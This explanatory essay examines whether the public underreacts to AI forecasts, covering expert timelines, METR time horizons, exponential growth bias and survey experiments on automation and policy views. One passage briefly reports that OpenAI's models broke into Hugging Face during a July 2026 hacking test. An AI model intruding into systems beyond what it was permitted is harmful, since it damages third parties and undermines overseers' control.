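# Public underreaction to AI progress and forecasts

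## The forecasts and what counts as reacting to them

Public underreaction to AI progress is the claim that people and institutions have done less about recent advances in artificial intelligence (AI), and about forecasts of bigger ones, than they warrant. Many researchers and company heads expect AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual work within a few decades, and some expect it within a year or two. Some also warn of catastrophe. In September 2026 the head of a safety research team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr ran in Greek (2026). The same article suggested that the two preceding months might be remembered as the time when such fears reached the wider public, so the claim of underreaction needs testing.

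Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters define AGI differently, and those differences can move the forecast date by decades. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, regardless of its test scores. A time horizon is a narrower measure, based on the length of tasks a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. A three-hour horizon at 80% means that the model succeeds at about four in five tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, not that the model works for three hours.

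### What forecasters expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, gave 2047.

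These dates apply only if the condition holds, and the panel's median chance of that is 80%. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. So "experts expect AGI in 2050" puts this panel's forecast a little too early.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, Portfolio, Hungary, 2026). The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast for when every occupation could be automated was 2098.

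That gap of 56 years is odd, since occupations consist of tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had found an even larger gap in the 2023 survey and could not explain it. They also asked about machine intelligence in two ways. Respondents who named the year in which its chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who estimated the chance for specified years put it 34 years away. The 2042 figure also calls for caution because only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. Staff of the leading companies were probably underrepresented, and all the replies came before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

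Dates run earlier on Metaculus, a site where volunteers enter and revise forecasts. An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median of July 2032, with the middle half of the forecast between November 2027 and December 2041. The median had moved to June 2033 by late October 2025, as a related Metaculus question page by Anthony (2020) shows, and Longterm Wiki records a median of September 2032 from March 2026. The criteria, which Manifold's question of the same name repeats, include a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which a system must pass for human while judges try to expose it using text, images and audio. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticizes the definition as too strict in one way, because it includes robotics, which lags, and too loose in another, because a system could satisfy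 it and still fail at most remote jobs. The volunteers also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It had long forecast when AI would reach "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this point had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged a weakness in the method: nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

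In November the group changed its forecast again, this time by much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so it is a poor guide to what will happen if people do react.

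A report from METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, moved them most. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, by METR's central estimate, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

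Other close observers interpreted the events of the same autumn differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real, messy work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. The disagreement partly follows where people work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in 2025. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories, although 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

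The heads of those laboratories seldom give a probability, and their definitions tend to be loose. OpenAI has set a target of building an AI researcher by March 2028. Its president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that its Astra model might begin the era of AGI. In October Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (quoted in *2027*, on the Random Archivist blog). Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

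Commercial interest influences all of this, but it does not obviously explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down two months before a planned listing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the essay in which he did so.

A forecast date for AGI means very little without a definition of AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining what would count. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a fairly modest definition of AGI as able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already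 exists. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone who shrugs at "AGI by 2030" may think AGI has already arrived and changed little, rather than doubt the technology.

Even a well-defined AGI would take time to reach most people. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts capability and adoption separately. It gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. It then gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years later, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten.

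### From a forecast to an action

Even if a forecast is sound and could lead to something useful, a person has to go through several steps before she acts on it. She has to notice the forecast, or the progress behind it, and believe it to some degree. She has to worry, which means connecting the event with something she cares about. She then has to give AI enough priority among her other concerns to spend time or money on it. Her priority for AI can be low even when her worry is high. For example, she may say that AI frightens her when a pollster asks about it, and still put rent and health care first. She also needs efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that she can take it. If she does act, she might retrain, save differently, join a group, write to a legislator or change her vote.

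Modest losses along this path multiply. If 70% of the people who reached each of the six steps got through it, about 12% would act (0.7 to the sixth power), although no single step would look like a failure. The 70% is invented and real steps are less tidy, but the arithmetic shows why a low rate of action does not reveal where the response weakened. People also don't always take the steps in order. Someone can oppose a data center over her electricity bill with no opinion on AGI. People also watch one another at every step, so seeing calm neighbors can weaken belief as easily as action.

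Institutions go through similar steps. A ministry can have a well-informed analyst (noticing) and a minister who finds the analysis convincing (believing), but still have no slot for the issue in the legislative calendar (ranking).

### Three meanings of underreaction

Calling a response too small assumes a standard for how large it should be, and a person who changes nothing may meet that standard. Suppose Nora, a payroll accountant, thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, by which she means AI that could do nearly all office jobs. She has changed nothing in her life, including her job, her savings and her vote. People who say she underreacts could be making any of three different complaints.

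They may mean that she has updated too little on the evidence. Nora's 40% alone can't show whether she has. It is twice what the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert implies for 2039, four years later and on a stricter definition, while the AI Futures Project gives similar odds for comparable AI before 2028. The better test is how far she moved her forecast when evidence came in. Under probability theory, her new odds should equal her old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. At 40%, her odds are 2 to 3. If she reads about METR's findings and judges them three times as likely in a world on course for AGI by 2035 as in one that is not, her odds should become 2 to 1, or 67%. If she then moves only to 45%, she has underreacted by her own reading of the evidence. If she thinks the findings are equally likely in both worlds,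 she should not move at all, and the disagreement is then about the findings.

Showing underreaction in real people requires measuring their beliefs at two dates, or running a survey experiment that gives randomly chosen respondents the evidence and compares them with the rest. It also requires a defensible estimate of how strong the evidence is. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people how large AI's effect would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points, the superforecasters' by 0.39, and the public's, which started lower, by 0.07. These results are consistent with the public updating too little, but also with the public having heard less of the news or the experts having overshot.

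Specialists are also accused of underreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argued that anyone who substantially changed their views because of METR's report had misjudged the situation beforehand. He noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

A second complaint is that, even if Nora's 40% forecast is reasonable, her conduct doesn't fit it. Whether that is true depends on what else she believes. Suppose she thinks that AGI by 2035 would bring a one-in-four chance of losing her job, which would cost her $200,000 in earnings. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 0.25 × $200,000, or $20,000. A retraining course costs $6,000. If she expects the course to halve the loss, it is worth $10,000 to her, and not taking it contradicts her beliefs (setting aside the time and trouble of retraining). But if she suspects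 that AI will soon do the new job too, so that the course would cut the loss by only a fifth, it is worth $4,000 to her, and she is right not to take it, even though her forecast is still 40%.

So if a survey finds that people give high probabilities but haven't changed their lives, that doesn't yet show they are inconsistent. To show that, a researcher needs to know each person's probability, the consequences they expect, what they think their options would achieve, and what they did. It also helps to know whether someone who says 40% believes it on ordinary days or came up with the figure because they were asked.

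The third complaint is that Nora does less than would be best, whatever she believes. Judging this requires the best available estimate of how likely AGI is, what the available actions would achieve, and the harm from acting early and turning out wrong. Waiting may have option value, which is the gain from postponing a costly or irreversible decision until more is known. Anyone making this complaint also has to specify whom the action would be best for. One letter to a legislator may do nothing for Nora, while a million letters might change the law in a way that protects her, so she can be sensible about her own interests and still belong to a public that does too little. An opinion poll can't establish that the public does too little, because that depends on the effects of policies and on a judgment about how much risk a society should accept.

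One of these complaints can also apply to a person when another doesn't. Nora's brother thinks AGI is impossible and does nothing about it, so his actions fit his beliefs, but he may still have ignored good evidence. If neither he nor Nora could do anything useful to prepare, he would be wrong about the technology but no less prepared for it than she is.

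## Why rapid progress is hard to notice

To update on AI progress, people have to see some of it and have a fair sense of how fast it is going. Psychologists have studied the difficulty of judging speed since the 1970s, mostly using invented series of numbers, interest rates and epidemics. They call it exponential growth bias, the tendency to project steady multiplication as if it were steady addition.

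Suppose a quantity rises from 100 to 200 in a year. The next year it will reach 300 if it keeps gaining 100 a year, or 400 if it keeps doubling. Those figures are not very different, so someone who assumed the wrong pattern would have little reason to notice at first. Ten years from the start, the quantity will be 1,100 in the first case and 102,400 in the second.

### Straight lines and doublings

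In the best-known experiment, *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people figures that grew about 2.7-fold each year and asked them to estimate, by intuition, the figure for 1979, the tenth in the series. At that growth rate it would be about 22,000, but nine in ten participants estimated less than half that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a simple model of how people extend exponential growth, in which they multiply but use only a fraction of the true exponent, typically less than a fifth. If a series grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) at each step, a person who uses a fifth of the exponent continues it by a factor of e to the power 0.2, or about 1.22. After five more steps, the true series has grown 148-fold and hers has grown 2.7-fold. Her curve still grows exponentially,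 but it looks nearly flat next to the real one. Showing people more of the series did not help, so another year of AI results may not correct anyone's sense of the pace.

People underestimate exponential growth less when it is described as a doubling time than as a percentage rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people about a disease that would reach roughly a million cases. When the growth was given as 26% a day, 90% of participants guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When practically the same growth was given as a doubling every three days, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. People did even worse when asked how many cases a slower spread would prevent, so those who underestimate growth probably also underestimate the benefit of slowing it.

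Graphs have a similar effect. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, participants underestimated growth most when the graph had an ordinary scale. They came close to the right answer on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people also do better with shrinking series, though even then only about a quarter of those shown numbers gave the statistically correct answer.

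The 1975 experiment is weak evidence by itself. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called it "seriously flawed" and criticized researchers for citing it for decades without catching its errors. But a later study also found the bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people, who extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones.

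Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. Respondents estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly installments, then the interest rate this implied. Someone who answers $1,200 may well give the rate as 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because she repays the money throughout the year and on average owes only a little over half of it. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that these households also had lower net worth. These are correlations, so a general lack of interest in money could explain both the errors and the low savings.

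People who misjudge exponential growth seldom look for help. Levy and Tasoff (2017, *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*) found in a laboratory experiment that people overrated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, with or without a spreadsheet.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested whether correcting the bias changes what people want done. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports three online experiments they ran with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of five recent days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%, even though it had already happened and they didn't have to forecast it.

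In the second experiment, some participants, chosen at random, first read three sentences warning that many people forget that the spread speeds up and giving the three-day doubling time. These participants' guesses curved upward more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more (P = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time).

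The third experiment is more revealing because all participants received the same two facts, the current number of cases and the doubling time. Some estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead directly, while others estimated it in five three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). So people can know a doubling time and still not grasp what it implies until they are guided through the steps.

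Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third experiment with 124 German students in November 2020. Students who got help with the doubling gave estimates 142% higher than the other students did. They also approved more of limits on personal contact, but not significantly more of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or hybrid teaching, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalyzed the American data and suspected that 10–15% of respondents had clicked at random or not read the questions properly, which would have pushed the estimates up. The effect on people's estimates looks solid, and the help probably also raises support for some measures, but for fewer than the American results suggest.

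None of these experiments concerned AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that exponential growth bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic and therefore easy to dismiss. That is plausible, but they support it with general research on the bias rather than a test using AI forecasts. AI test scores also differ from infection counts, because people already fear infections, whereas someone who extrapolates a test score perfectly still has to work out what it would mean for her.

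### Ninety minutes or twelve hours

Linear extrapolation of METR's time horizons would have underestimated the February 2026 figure by a factor of about eight. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached 60 minutes. That is a gain of about two and a half minutes a month. At that rate, the time horizon would have reached about 90 minutes in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours.

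Assuming exponential growth gives a closer estimate, but it is still much too low. Going from 3.5 to 60 minutes takes about 4.1 doublings, or one every 5.6 months, and another year at that pace gives about 4.4 hours. A reader with no exponential growth bias would therefore have guessed too low by a factor of nearly three, because growth had sped up. The bias explains only part of the surprise, and professional forecasters who follow these trends, such as the AI Futures Project, also underestimated them.

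The 12-hour figure is not strictly comparable with the two earlier ones, because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. But a change of that size can't explain an eightfold gap. A better reason for caution is that METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and 12 hours is close to that limit.

### What most users see

Most people judge AI by the version they use and the news that reaches them, rather than by a series of figures. In *How my students think about AI*, dvd, a pseudonymous instructor who teaches global politics at a public university in the United States, describes the views this can produce. The account draws on students' written submissions, class discussions and a day-long workshop in spring and summer 2026. The students had no sense that AI had progressed rapidly. They had used chatbots since soon after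 ChatGPT appeared, and GPT-4 could already do most of what they wanted, apart from making images and video. They expected new versions to arrive like new iPhones, with plenty of hype and little change in daily use.

Schoolwork hides progress when a chatbot can already do everything a student asks of it. If it wrote a good enough high-school essay in 2023, a much better model will also write a good enough one. A commenter on the post suggested that the students had never given the older model the college-level problems it would have failed. dvd added that someone may ask more of a chatbot at 19 than at 16 without realizing it.

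Much of the recent progress has been in long professional tasks, and people have to know how hard those tasks used to be to be impressed by it. dvd's students, few of whom had ever programmed, each worked on a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They found it useful but were mainly surprised that building software was so easy. An experienced programmer watching them could have recognized that the same work used to take a week.

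Many people also judge AI by a free or older model. One commenter described his brother, a recent software engineering graduate in Britain, who sometimes pasted in answers from ChatGPT and had never heard of Claude Code. The brother doubted that a job interviewer would ask about AI, but the whole interview was about it. He later found another engineering job, where he still uses only the free version of ChatGPT and his colleagues seldom discuss AI. Another commenter asked one model to connect his washing machine to his home automation system and got useless advice. He then tried a different model on a heavier reasoning setting, which did the job well. If he had tried only the first model, he would have underestimated what AI could already do.

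People may not notice that a model is good if they use it badly. According to dvd, many students had never thought to give a chatbot the syllabus, slides and readings before using it to study, and they blamed the model for the poor results. Their professors also kept telling them that AI was unreliable, which made them more skeptical that it had improved.

These anecdotes don't show how many people use which models, or how many would change their minds after a week with a better one.

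People also get used to new abilities quickly. One commenter pointed out that most people would probably deny that smartphones had improved much in ten years until they had to use a ten-year-old phone. dvd tried something like this by having students talk to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The students conceded that there had been progress since then, but GPT-2 seemed ancient to them because it had come out when they were in middle school. When they learned that computers had beaten people at chess before they were born, they wondered why so little had happened since.

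When dvd asked students whether AI would be able to do a particular thing by a particular year, they often gave fairly aggressive forecasts but denied that this was fast. They would therefore look much more skeptical if surveyed on whether AI was advancing quickly than if surveyed on what it would do by 2030.

News can also fail to reach people. None of the students in dvd's summer course had heard that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test in July 2026. When dvd explained it, their reaction was roughly that a model told to hack had hacked, so they would not have thought the incident important even if they had heard about it earlier.

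All this comes from one teacher, dvd, who summarized discussions at one university and disagrees with the students about progress. Another instructor, who taught undergraduates about AI at a state school that year, had not particularly noticed the students' belief or its opposite. The public's rating of AI's effect barely moved in the Forecasting Research Institute's broader surveys, which fits dvd's account but doesn't explain it.

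### When little has changed nearby

The students may have a better case than dvd allows. Most things that grow exponentially eventually run into limits, and Schonger and Sele point out that a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, may describe such growth better in the long run. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, almost doubles each year at first, and can never exceed 100. On a logistic curve, it reaches about 7.5 after three years and about 91 after ten. Someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict about 1,000 after ten years, which is too high by a factor of eleven. Someone who extends a straight line through the first three years will predict about 23, which is too low by a factor of four.

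In most laboratory studies, the exponential answer is correct because the experimenters chose the series, but no one yet knows how METR's series of time horizons will continue. Nora's doubt that the horizons will keep doubling is therefore not enough to show that she is biased. She would be biased if she accepted that they would double every six months and still expected only a small increase. Up to February 2026, the horizons showed no sign of leveling off, which is evidence against a nearby limit but not much evidence about a more distant one.

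The trend could also continue without changing most people's days. An employer who can't easily tell a model's successes from its failures may gain very little from one that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, as Naam argued. Even when a system is reliable, employers need budgets, training and someone willing to answer for its mistakes before they can use it. If Nora says her payroll office runs much as it did in 2023, she is probably right, and she knows the office better than any forecaster does.

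A payroll worker would be wrong to treat her unchanged office as strong evidence that AI progress is slow. Suppose she thinks rapid and slow progress are equally likely. Because payroll departments adopt new technology slowly, she thinks her office would have an 80% chance of being unchanged by now even if progress is rapid, compared with 95% if it is slow. Seeing no change should then lower her probability of rapid progress from 50% to about 46%. It would be much stronger evidence if she worked at a software company, where rapid progress should have shown up early.

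People near the frontier can make the opposite mistake. A commenter who works in software suggested that technical people's vantage point leads them to overstate their forecasts, and that the truth might lie somewhere in between. A programmer whose job has changed completely in a year may assume that every other job is about to change as much, but her workplace is no more typical than Nora's.

People who don't notice AI progress aren't necessarily calm about AI. The same students who saw it as a mature, slowly changing technology also had very bleak expectations of it, and at least a plurality agreed that AI would have taken the jobs they hoped for by the time they graduated.

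## What changes when people are told the forecasts

People who ignore AI forecasts may not have heard them. Researchers can check this with survey experiments, which so far have mostly concerned lost jobs rather than catastrophe. In several, people became more worried or corrected their beliefs, but still wanted the same policies.

### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts predicted AI and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group saw a different year for this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated how much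 they worried about job loss, and gave their views on policies including limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income.

Forecasting an earlier date generally didn't raise people's concern or their support for any of these three policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they didn't want different policies.

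UC Merced's announcement, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is confusing on this point. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Only the second statement fits Menon and Zhang's own summary. Reading a forecast raised concern, but an earlier date did not raise it further.

The results also don't show that people fear distant automation more than imminent automation. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the difference between two groups of that size must be about 5.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the 2026 and 2030 texts each raised worry by 5 points and the 2060 text raised it by 6, only the 2060 result would be significant, though a one-point gap between texts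 could easily be chance. The three groups combined would be 5.3 points above the control group, which would also be significant because the threshold for this larger comparison is only 4.6 points. These effects are invented, but they produce the pattern that Menon and Zhang found.

The null results have the same limits. A comparison of two such groups has at least a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect of one text only if the true effect is about 8 points or more. A large jump in support for a basic income is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a rise of 3 or 4 points.

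Menon and Zhang started from construal level theory, the idea that people think more concretely about near events than distant ones. If nearness makes a threat feel real, a forecast for 2026 should alarm people more than one for 2060. But the theory may be weaker than it once looked. When researchers repeated its classic experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, distance in time changed how concretely people thought by only 0.08 standard deviations.

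The texts also made people predict automation only slightly sooner, if at all. So most of those who read in March 2024 that experts expected transformative AI by 2026 apparently did not come to expect it themselves, and they were right about teachers and nurses. According to UC Merced, the researchers suggested that the 2060 date may have worked better because it was more credible. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test how credible people found each date.

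Some of the policy questions were also a poor test of whether people took the forecast seriously. Someone who reads that AI will soon replace programmers, clerks, teachers and nurses, and believes it, has little reason to ask for more retraining, since by the same forecast the jobs she might retrain for are going too. Nora was in the same position when she suspected that AI would soon do the job her course prepared her for. Average support for retraining could stay the same even if some people became keener on it and others gave up on it.

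### Believing the forecast and wanting the same policies

Zhang had found something similar before chatbots became popular. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which she told Americans how many jobs automation might destroy. People who blamed trade and immigration for lost jobs did not change their minds when shown that automation was the bigger threat. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the information also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. She later published the work as *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022).

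*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) points out in its review of earlier work that Zhang's respondents changed their beliefs about automation. Axios reports that they "didn't shift their beliefs", but that is true only of their beliefs about trade and immigration. Their policy preferences stayed the same whether Zhang gave them general information or information about their own job. Disbelief can't fully explain this, because they accepted at least part of what she told them.

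Another American experiment suggests why. Participants who read a story about automation became more anxious about American jobs in general, but they did not want more government intervention. They did not see automation as especially unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in automating. People who think their employers are entitled to replace them with machines may fear being replaced without expecting the government to prevent it.

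Some workers also expect to gain from AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preprint on Western Europe, starts from the finding that people whose jobs are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects. If they expect to gain more from working with AI than they lose from competing with it, exposure could weaken their support for redistribution. So an accountant who is told that AI can do much of accounting may expect to become more productive rather than to lose her job.

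A few experiments did change what people wanted. Golin and Rauh surveyed about 4,300 American workers for *The Impact of Fear of Automation* and found that information about how likely people in a given occupation were to lose their jobs changed the levels of taxation and government handouts that the workers preferred. Workers who feared automation more were also more likely to intend to join a union, retrain or switch occupations. This is a correlation, though, and people who are insecure for other reasons might both fear automation and want a union.

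Golin and Rauh's use of probabilities raises a problem for all these experiments, because a forecast can reassure people as well as alarm them. Suppose half the workers in an occupation think they have a 10% chance of losing their job and the other half think they have a 50% chance. If a researcher tells them all that the figure is 30%, the first half should become more worried and the second half less. The average level of worry might not change, even though everyone changed their mind. To detect this, a researcher has to ask for each person's estimate before giving the figure, then check whether that person moved toward it.

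The effect of information also depends on which policy people are asked about. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021) gave Spanish respondents information about technological risks. It did not increase their support for compensating workers who lose out, but it did increase their support for slowing technological change. Still, most respondents thought new technology at work was good, and few wanted to slow it down.

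*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read news about technology's effect on jobs, in some cases on their own type of job. On average they responded modestly, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI and became more supportive of regulation. A headline about AI and legal work probably means more to someone who can picture which parts of the work AI would take over.

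### Using AI instead of reading about it

Perhaps people need to see what AI can do before they take forecasts seriously. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues tested this with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. They gave everyone three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. To motivate people to do the tasks well, they promised a bonus to the best 10% in each group.

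Showing people what AI can do can make them want less regulation. In a study by Haslberger and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as good for themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI.

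The users did, however, become more supportive of government-provided training, and perhaps slightly more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. Haslberger and colleagues attribute this to users expecting to do well out of AI themselves but worrying about people who would not. They had not planned to test this explanation, so it needs a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

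The averages also hide some odd differences between groups. The share of women who feared losing out to someone with better technological skills was 13% in the control group and 7% among ChatGPT users, while for men it was 8% and 10%. For people without a university degree, it rose from 6% to 14%. The whole increase in support for training came from men. Some differences will appear by chance if a sample is split in enough ways, so I would not build a theory on these. Still, "no effect on fear" may be a poor description of what happened to particular people.

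All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, because the survey company could not build the chatbot into the questionnaire. Only 30% used it weekly and 23% never used it, but the control group already knew about it, which probably shrank the difference between the groups. The participants also used the ChatGPT of 2023 for half an hour, on tasks where it made a handy assistant, rather than watching an AI agent do a week of their work without them. In more recent survey data, by contrast, workers who use AI for more hours a week are more afraid that it will replace them, even within the same occupation. But those hours were not assigned at random, and frightened workers may use AI more to keep up.

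The medium probably doesn't explain why some experiments moved people and others did not. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) reports a test of the same material as an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with pictures and a short text. The video moved people no more than the long text did, and slightly less than the long text with pictures. The test was about foreign policy, but it is a reason not to assume that a vivid film about AI will succeed where a page of text failed.

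Personal relevance is a more likely explanation, though the evidence for it is mixed. Figures for people's own occupations changed some preferences in Golin and Rauh's experiment, while job-specific information changed none in Zhang's. Whether people encounter AI as a threat or as a tool also seems to matter. The Spanish respondents read about a risk and wanted to slow technology down, and the British ones used a helpful program and wanted fewer limits on it. But Menon and Zhang's texts also described a threat and did not increase support for limits. The few experiments so far differ in country, year, wording and policy, so nobody can yet say which difference matters.

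### Whether people already expect advanced AI

The US public expects advanced AI sooner than many experts do, according to the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs with nationally representative samples. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast and only 2.5% thought it was too slow. Telling such people that AI may transform work by 2030 would not correct a complacent belief, because many of them already expect AI to advance quickly.

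Disbelief is more likely to be the obstacle in Sweden. In a survey of Swedes, 82.6% expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, 40.9% expected mass unemployment and only 28.4% expected AGI. They tended to put the medical advances 6 to 10 years away and AGI more than 20 years away. A forecast of AGI by 2030 would contradict what most of them believe, so it could change their views more, as long as they found it credible.

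The two surveys used different questions, and definitions alone can change the dates a lot, so their results don't prove that Americans and Swedes disagree. Asking about a specific ability avoids some of this problem. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. On this question, the public expected slower progress than either other group, the reverse of the AIMS result.

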